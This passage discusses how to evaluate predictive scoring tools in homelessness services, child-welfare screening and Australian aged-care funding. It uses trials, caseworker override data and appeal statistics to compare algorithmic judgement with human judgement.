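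A review of ten cases in which workers had moved a family down found that most of the families needed an apartment quickly and had no money for one, and Homebase could not provide that kind of help. Program leaders also said that staff had moved some families down because those families had already applied for shelter, so in those cases the outcome caused the decision.

### Letting chance decide

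Random assignment is the most reliable remedy. If chance determines who gets help, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers still have to follow both groups equally well and assume that helping one family does not affect another. That assumption can fail where housing is scarce, because a family that gets help with rent may take a cheap apartment that another family would otherwise have rented.

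Many agencies are reluctant to withhold help for a trial, but sometimes people have already missed out on it by chance. Vajiac and colleagues describe a study in Chicago that compared people who called a rental assistance program when it had money with people who called when it had run out. Those who called when it had money were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months. The comparison works if the same kinds of people call at both times.

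Trials also need a lot of people. In the Chicago study, only 2% of the families who sought help and were not offered it entered a shelter, according to the Lab for Economic Opportunities, a research center at the University of Notre Dame. A trial would need about 2,300 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a program that halves that risk.

Los Angeles County is running a trial of a program that uses a predictive model to find people at high risk of homelessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025) reported that half of the people selected from the model's list are offered money and a case manager, while the others never know they were chosen. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, reported that only 35%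 of those assigned to outreach had enrolled. If enrolling reduced homelessness by 10 percentage points, the difference between everyone assigned to outreach and everyone in the comparison group would be only 3.5 points. Blackwell and colleagues expected results in 2027 at the earliest, and California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* still listed the trial as ongoing in August 2026.

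Even a clear success would not show that the model chooses better than caseworkers, because the trial has no group chosen by caseworkers. Vajiac and colleagues were planning a trial that could compare the two. They would take one list of tenants from the model and another from the existing process, then randomly choose who on each list got help. Here are some invented results.

| Who made the list | Homeless without help | Homeless with help | Reduction |
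|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Existing process | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

The model finds people at much greater risk, but the existing process prevents more homelessness with the same number of places. A county that looked only at the people who got no help would not see this and would choose the model.

A county could also limit a trial to cases where its caseworkers and the machine disagree. If they would give a flat to different families, the county could toss a coin to decide. Researchers would then have to follow both families, because a bad choice may harm the one that misses out.

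### Lenient workers and sharp cutoffs

Without a trial, researchers can sometimes estimate a program's effect from differences between workers. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 100 clients to each of two workers, and one enrolls 40 in a program while the other enrolls 20. If 26 of the first worker's clients become homeless and 30 of the second's do, the 20 extra enrollments seem to have prevented 4 cases of homelessness, or one for every five extra enrollments.

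This calculation assumes that the lenient worker would enroll everyone the strict worker would. It also assumes that workers affect clients' outcomes only by deciding whether to enroll them. The second assumption fails if a worker who enrolls more people also gives them better advice.

During its pilot, the Los Angeles program assigned people to case managers at random, after allowing for language and household type. Blackwell and colleagues found that having a manager whose enrollment rate was 13.3 points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by 12.7 points and lowered their chance of using temporary housing or street outreach by 1.8 points. Dividing 1.8 by 0.127 would suggest that enrolling prevented such use for 14 people in every 100, although only 4.9% of the sample used these services. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the managers may have helped in ways other than enrolling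 people. Blackwell and colleagues avoid this division because the managers also provided services.

When a score has a cutoff, researchers can also compare families just below it with families just above it. This works only if nobody can manipulate the scores. In New York, Mullen and colleagues counted 4,269 cases with a score of 6, 10,634 with a score of 7 and 7,756 with a score of 8. They suggest that staff may have been helping families reach the 7 points needed for full services, although some low-scoring families may also have left before finishing the application. In either case, families on the two sides of the cutoff probably differed in other ways besides their scores.

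### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers can also compare people who got help with similar people who did not. This works only if the records include every important fact that affected both who got help and what happened to them.

In the Los Angeles pilot, 335 of the 1,620 people referred to the program enrolled. After adjusting for many recorded differences, Blackwell and colleagues found that 1.8% of those who enrolled used temporary housing or street outreach within 18 months, compared with 6.2% of those who did not enroll. If enrolling caused the difference, it reduced use of these services by 71%. But someone in the middle of an eviction may be both harder to reach and more likely to become homeless, and the records did not show who was being evicted.

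A project in St. Louis tried to estimate how each household would have fared with each type of help. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, fitted a model to records of 13,940 households from before the city adopted coordinated entry. It estimated each household's chance of needing homeless services again within two years after emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid re-housing or, where eligible, homelessness prevention. The researchers then reassigned 10,043 of the households to the places available in the week they arrived, choosing the assignment that minimized

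Σ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is household i's estimated chance of returning after service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if not. Each household gets one service, and no service exceeds its capacity. In effect, this allocation prioritizes benefit.

In reality, 2,765 households returned. The model estimated 2,855 returns under the original placements and 2,611 under the new ones. That is a reduction of 244 from the model's own estimate, or 154 (5.6%) from the actual number. About 21% of households were assigned a service that raised their estimated risk. When the researchers capped the increase in any household's risk at 5 points, the total number of returns changed little.

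The researchers could check the model's predictions only for the service each household received, where its AUC was 0.75. The estimates for other services are reliable only if caseworkers did not act on important facts missing from the records. But a comparison between caseworkers and a machine is partly meant to test whether caseworkers know such facts and use them well.

In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery* (2023), Kube, Das and Fowler worked with local partners to turn similar estimates into rules that people could read and dispute. Households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) got priority for transitional housing, and families with children but fewer than two of these problems got priority for rapid re-housing. In a simulation, the rules reduced the share of households returning from 27.8% to 26.8% at about the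 same cost.

The researchers' original rule also counted mental health problems as a reason for transitional housing. They removed this criterion after the model estimated that people with such problems did relatively badly there. The estimate may be right, but if caseworkers had sent the most seriously ill people to transitional housing, and the records did not show how ill they were, the housing would look less helpful than it was.

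### When health costs stood in for health needs

An algorithm can make perfect predictions of the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that helped a hospital choose patients for a program of extra care. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong with it.

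Costs depend on how much care people get as well as how ill they are. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

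The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

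Homeless services can make the same mistake. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge that their models count people as homeless only if they use homeless services, so someone sleeping in a car or on a friend's sofa may not count. If Maria keeps sleeping in her car and never goes to a shelter, the records could show her as a success. *Assessing Racial Heterogeneity in “Housing First” Supports’ Effectiveness Among Older Adults* notes a similar problem in Los Angeles, where people who move away, or who return to the street without meeting an outreach worker, are not recorded as returning to homelessness.

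### Choosing the outcome

Among the four invented households competing for one place, the household at greatest risk was neither the worst off now nor the one that would gain most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* discusses a similar problem in a real unemployment program. The program's model predicted how long people would claim benefits, but those predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from its services.

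Elsewhere, people at higher risk may also benefit more from help. Shinn and colleagues found signs that Homebase helped higher-risk families more. Mullen and colleagues found that, among families with a score of 8, those who got brief services were 9.7 percentage points more likely to apply for shelter than those who got full services. At a score of 13, the gap was 17.4 percentage points. But few high-scoring families got brief services, and workers chose which ones did.

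*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources (2024)* found that choosing people by risk tended to do more good than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated benefit did better still when the estimates were accurate enough, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people. But real datasets can be too small to provide such estimates, so an agency may reasonably use risk, which is easier to predict.

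The choice of outcome can determine whether a program appears to work. In the Los Angeles pilot, the large reduction was in the use of temporary housing and street outreach. The trial's main outcome was any recorded homelessness, which occurred among 26.6% of people who enrolled and 30.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results also depend on how long outcomes are tracked. Of 100 tenants whom the Allegheny model picked in May 2019, 25 became homeless within a year and 32 within four years, so seven who looked like mistakes after one year became homeless later. Whether a county counts shelter stays within a year or hospital admissions or deaths over five years, it is making a judgement about need, because outcome data cannot show which of these matters most.

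### What each kind of evidence can establish

A well-run trial can show that caseworkers are all making the same mistake. The hypothetical machine that used hospital letters scored lower because it disagreed with caseworkers, but a trial could show that its choices prevent more deaths. Only outcome evidence can show such an improvement, and for a county deciding how to use its places, that evidence is more useful than a high rate of agreement.

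Checking agreement can reveal problems that don't show up in outcomes. Nurses who independently picked out the sickest patients might have noticed that the hospital algorithm was passing over Black patients, even though its cost predictions were accurate. Caseworkers can also judge someone's present suffering, which may not appear in later records, and they can do so before the county risks using a machine on real applicants.

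Caseworkers can also assess a single unusual decision. If the county houses Peter and he does well, he might have managed anyway, and if he does badly, housing him may still have been the right choice. Researchers would need many people like him to learn much from what happened, but several good caseworkers could read his file today and explain why a low score is a mistake.

Better outcomes also do not show that a machine judges need as a caseworker does. The St. Louis assignment program searched only for the arrangement with the fewest expected returns, regardless of who was in greatest danger. A trial might show that such a program prevents more homelessness than caseworkers do. That would be a good reason to consider using it, even though it is not designed to identify who is most in need.

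## What happens when workers can overrule the score, and when they cannot?

In most services, a worker sees the score and then makes the decision, so the results depend on when she follows the score and when she overrules it. The best evidence on this comes from American child protection agencies, where staff are free to disregard the score. In Australian home care for older people, by contrast, an algorithm has set each person's funding since November 2025, and the assessor who met that person cannot change the result.

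### The Allegheny score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The county cannot investigate every report, so screeners decide which families an investigator should visit. Like housing caseworkers, they judge who most needs something scarce, though a family may well not want the visit.

Since August 2016 the screeners have used a predictive system called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it worked in its early years. The tool drew on county records about everyone connected with a report, including their past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health services. One model estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance that the child would be reported again. The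 tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score that any child in the report received from either model.

A placement score of 18 or more makes the report a "mandatory screen-in", though the screener may still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. The label depends only on the placement model, so a score of 19 for the chance of another report does not trigger it.

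### When the displayed score was wrong

After introducing the tool, the county discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. The software sometimes returned a zero for a fact that was in the county's records. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and the screeners could not tell which from the score alone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports on which the screeners had a choice. Staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it only because of an error. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have carried the mandatory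 label, whatever score was displayed.

The screeners had given the tool some weight. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

The screeners probably caught many of the errors because they could look up the same records and had learned to do so before the tool existed. A screener who saw four earlier investigations in the file would have had reason to doubt a score of 6. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that new staff who have always had a score may be less practised at this.

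The figure for mistaken labels is less impressive, because staff still investigated more than half of the families labeled by mistake, and the gap between 66% and 57% is only 9 points. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller alleged. But requiring a supervisor's signature to overrule a label also makes it easier to go along with a mistake than to correct it.

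The recalculation may also have made the screeners' judgment look slightly better than it was. The county's information about a family can change as a case develops, for instance about which adult is the suspected abuser. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have recognized that the original score was too low, when her decision to investigate had itself led to the increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the technical fault did.

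The study counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from what the model should have displayed. It therefore shows that experienced workers can often catch a faulty calculation. It is harder for them to catch a correct calculation that misjudges a family, because the records they look up will be consistent with the score.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those that the Allegheny score alone would have produced. After they published their results in 2022, the county told them the data contained errors and sent a new set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the whole analysis with the new data. The table gives the corrected figures.

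| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's disparity. The last two rows support this, but the first two are almost the same. The racial gap in workers' decisions was about as large after the tool arrived as before, so the tool seems to have neither widened the gap nor narrowed it much.

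The simulated rule would also mean investigating many more families. It covers every child with a high score, or 59% of the Black and white children in the data, while the workers investigated 47%. The county probably could not have afforded that many investigations, and would have had to raise the threshold if it let the score decide. The comparison does not show whether the gap would be larger or smaller at that higher threshold.

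The correction reversed the result on accuracy. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither can claim to be more accurate. Their measure also has the selective labels problem, since an investigation can itself lead to a placement. And it scores screeners at what Stapleton and colleagues call "a game they are not actually playing", because the model predicts placements two years ahead, while screeners want to know whether a child needs a visit this week.

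### A randomized trial in Colorado

None of this shows whether any children were safer. In 2020 Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Allegheny tool, and several colleagues found a link between its scores and children's hospital injuries. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites that work to support using injuries as a sign of maltreatment, and reports a similar link in a large Colorado county that used a related tool. Among children whose screeners could not see the score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. The score was therefore informative about harm, but that does not mean it helped anyone make better decisions.

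To find out whether it helped, Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could open the tool and see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home within two years. For the rest, the screen showed no score. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group.

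The model used several hundred facts from past records and had an AUC of 0.76. It did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model lacked. They consulted the score in at least 73% of cases where they could, and they were free to disregard it.

Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit that often go with maltreatment. The index result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about 0.10. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Hospital visits are also an indirect sign of maltreatment, because a neglected child may never see a doctor. Still, this is the only randomized trial evidence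 in this field that giving caseworkers a score prevented harm.

With the score in front of them, the teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. This improvement did not come from following the score, because they investigated about the same share of families as before and no more of the children with high scores. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The teams also wrote more in their notes about family structure and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up a long history in one number and left the team more time for the new allegation.

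A family that scores 19 may already have had six investigations, and a seventh might not help. Another that scores 8 may have been coping until the father moved back in last week. A worker who thinks about what a visit could achieve will sometimes choose the second family, because she is applying the benefit-first principle, whereas the tool estimates risk.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, in both children's safety and fairness. This estimate comes from simulation, and nobody has tested it because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the score decided alone. The findings about race also need caution, because only 3.6% of the children were recorded as Black.

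### What caseworkers do with a score they disagree with

Transcripts of meetings can show how workers discuss a score, which records of their decisions do not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had just begun using a similar tool and gave some teams, chosen at random, access to the score.

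When the score agreed with the team, people were pleased and moved on, and nobody questioned it. When it fell in the middle of the scale, they found it useless. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When it disagreed with them, they usually explained it away:

- They said that it relied too much on a family's history. One team set aside a 19 because the old concerns had already been investigated.
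- They suspected that it gave too much weight to certain facts, such as a parent's drinking. The workers cared more about whether a parent had driven drunk with the child in the car.
- They pointed to things it left out, such as a new stepfather, a custody dispute or a counselor who was already seeing the family.

These objections were often reasonable. The tool did leave out the new report. But some workers were also guessing, because they had not read the training materials and did not know which records the tool used. The workers examined the score's weaknesses only when they disagreed with it, which would preserve their mistakes as well as their good judgements.

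A high score changed the decision in only two of the 207 cases. One team had decided not to investigate a child with cuts that might have been scratches, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the family already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions, but with only 207 reports, the estimate is imprecise. With a score 10 points higher, the odds of investigation could have been from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high. The tool may therefore have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

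A similar score barely changed decisions in Douglas County but reduced injuries elsewhere in Colorado, and one likely reason is timing. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to reach its own view before opening the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team looked at the score after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. Seeing the score earlier can affect what the team discusses, rather than only confirming or challenging a decision it has already made. If this is right, having workers record a decision before they see the score is the best way to measure their independent judgement, but it may also make the score less useful to them.

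Some evidence supports the opposite worry, that workers defer to the score. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares agencies before and after they adopted such tools, using national child protection records from 2010 to 2023. It found that the number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. It argues that workers short of time follow the recommendation by default and stop analyzing cases for themselves. That could happen, especially in offices without a daily team meeting. But falling confirmation rates are indirect evidence of what workers were thinking, and in Allegheny County the share of investigations that led to services for the family rose slightly, from 18% to 21%.

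### Australia removes the override

Support at Home is the Australian government's care program for older people living at home. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, which ran from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year at the launch in November 2025 (*Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a guide from the care provider Trilogy Care). Since July 2026 they have run from A$11,010 to A$80,137 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026). A person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,400 and A$20,500 a year, depending on the level.

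An assessor visits the person and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another assigns a priority category. The Australian National Audit Office report *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the funding algorithm "rules-based". HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the algorithm is not artificial intelligence. Like a points formula, it always produces the same level from the same answers.

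According to HelloCare, a May 2025 guide let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and the software had buttons for doing so. The department removed that option before the program began.

Suppose an assessor visits George, who has motor neurone disease (MND). He can still walk to the kitchen, but she has seen the disease before and expects him to need help with everything within months. The algorithm puts him at level 3, but she would put him at level 5, which is worth about A$18,200 more a year at current rates. She can describe his condition in her notes, but she cannot give him level 5. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argues that investigating individual complaints would miss the central problem, the algorithm itself.

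### What the algorithm is based on

The department cites about 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it drew on to revise the funding algorithm. Neither shows that the funding levels are right. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that people can answer them. Testing the levels requires comparing them with another judgement of what each person needs, or with what happens to people afterwards.

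Senate hearings revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it was introduced, according to Aged Care Guide, a website for older people and their families. This does not contradict the department's figures, because the department could have trialled the questions but not the rules that turn answers into money.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts helped develop those rules by reading people's answers and scoring how much support each person would need. If the designers fitted the algorithm to those scores, it models the experts' judgement and would keep any bias they shared. The department's totals don't show whether the designers did this, because they only count assessments.

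An expert who scores a set of answers sees only the form, while an assessor in George's kitchen can watch him lift a kettle. An algorithm could match the expert perfectly and still miss what the assessor sees. Its agreement with people who read forms would therefore be a poor reason to stop people who made visits from changing the result.

Open Forum raises two further objections. The first, which is serious, is that no studies have shown how well the assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare. The second is that the tool combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. Whether they do depends on the algorithm's rules for combining the results. If it adds them up, a score that is too high on one questionnaire will often offset a score that is too low on another. If assigning the correct level requires all 11 results to be right,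 and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all 11 will be right only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). Outsiders would need the exact rules to know which case is closer to the truth.

### Appeals

People who disagree with their result can appeal. Of the appeals that Aged Care Guide counted, 215 were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decided on the merits, 132 (59%) ended with the decision changed or set aside and 92 with it confirmed.

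People appeal when they think they have a good case, so this does not show that the algorithm is usually wrong. Here are two invented programs, each with 10,000 decisions.

| | Program with few errors | Program with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 35 | 35 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 59% | 59% |

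In the first program half the people with a wrong decision appeal, and in the second only one in 40 does. Appeals succeed at the same rate in both programs, although the second makes 20 times as many mistakes. Frail people may be especially unlikely to appeal. Some of the 215 who withdrew may have given up because they were ill, and others because the department had already fixed the problem. The figures do show that some decisions were wrong and that the assessor who visited could not correct them on the spot.

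### The department's case for consistency

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. The evidence on human assessors supports this argument. The Swiss psychiatrists, for example, disagreed widely about the same disability claimants. If Australian assessors disagreed even half as much, a person's care could depend heavily on which assessor they got. Allowing overrides could bring back that inconsistency, and it might help people with persistent families or sympathetic assessors more than people in greater need.

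Letting assessors overrule the score would also cost money, because assessors who can see a person struggling will probably raise levels more often than they lower them. If the budget is fixed, each increase means that somebody else gets less or waits longer.

But the algorithm guarantees the same level only for the same answers. If one assessor records that a woman washes herself without help, and another notices that she has not washed for a week, the algorithm will give her two different levels. Assessors who cannot change the level can still choose which answers to record, as some caseworkers did when they repeated a questionnaire until the score matched their opinion of the client. Removing the override may therefore have moved some discretion into the answers, where it is much harder to find than overrides, which the department could count.

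Whether overrides reduce mistakes depends on what share of the algorithm's wrong levels assessors correct and what share of its right ones they change to wrong ones. Suppose the algorithm gives 900 of 1,000 people the right level and 100 the wrong one. If assessors correct 60 of the wrong levels and spoil 5% of the right ones, 85 people end up with a wrong level (40 + 45). If they correct the same 60 but spoil 10% of the right ones, 130 people end up with a wrong level (40 + 90), which is more than the 100 there would have been without overrides. Because most levels are right to begin with, a small increase in the share spoiled can cancel out many corrections.

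The Allegheny screeners give some reason for optimism about the first rate, but they had a caller's account and could search the records. They were also deciding whether to send an investigator, who would soon find out more. Nobody has measured either rate for Australian assessors.

### What the official inquiries found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had run the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal power to replace a result, even one they thought clinically inappropriate. The public could not find out how the tool turned answers into levels, and the Ombudsman said it would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more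 open.

The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that people often did not owe. One was to give people a way to seek review, an explanation in plain language and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent specialists recalculate a person's level.

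The Ombudsman noted that the evidence for the tool came from trials and consultations involving earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. The investigation found fault with how the department makes and explains decisions. A process can be unfair even if most of its answers are good, and George has a legitimate complaint if nobody can tell him why he is at level 3. But the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one, as EconoTimes makes clear, so it leaves open whether an assessor would have chosen better.

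The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override.

A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November. It called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, and it blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Scoring can hardly explain all of the delay, because people have no score until they are assessed. The ANAO reported that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the program began, and that the average wait was 53.5 days.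 The committee could still be right that low levels or priority categories make people wait longer for enough care after assessment.

The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of that year.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

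The government could measure the things the two sides disagree about. The most useful first step would be to send two assessors separately to the same few hundred people, chosen at random. Each assessor would fill in the tool and write down the level she would give before seeing the algorithm's. The rest of the study would follow the rules of any fair imitation test.

How often an assessor agrees with the algorithm would mean little without the agreement between the two assessors. These invented results show why.

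| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| The two assessors give the same level | 45% | 80% |
| An assessor and the algorithm give the same level | 50% | 50% |
| The algorithm's level is lower than both assessors' | 12% | 40% |
| The algorithm's level is higher than both assessors' | 12% | 5% |

If the algorithm agrees with assessors slightly more than they agree with each other, and errs equally in both directions (Result A), a general override would mostly add noise, which would support the department. If assessors agree with each other and the algorithm usually assigns a lower level when it differs from them (Result B), that would support the department's critics. The comparison would also test the claim, reported by Open Forum, that the algorithm may systematically give less funding than experts would.

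The same visits would test the department's claim of consistency. If two assessors' answers about the same person often lead the algorithm to assign different levels, the standard rules have not made the results consistent.

Assessors could share a bias, such as being too generous, so specialists should then review a sample of the cases without knowing where each level came from. The sample should include cases where everyone agreed. The reviewers should look again at cases like George's after six months, when they could see whether the assessor's forecast was right.

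The strongest evidence would come from a trial in which assessors could change the level for a random half of new applicants, while the algorithm's level would stand for the other half. Both halves would need the same total budget. Otherwise, the group with overrides might do better only because it got more money. Researchers would compare hospital admissions, moves into nursing homes and deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital admissions from 20% to 18%, they would need about 6,000 people in each half, which is few for a system with more than 100,000 people in its queue.

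The route that opens in January will not be enough to answer the question, because exceptional cases are self-selected in much the same way as appeals. The department could learn far more by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen for everyone, whether or not they are allowed to use it. If it started in January, the independent review would have several months of disagreements to examine before its report is due.
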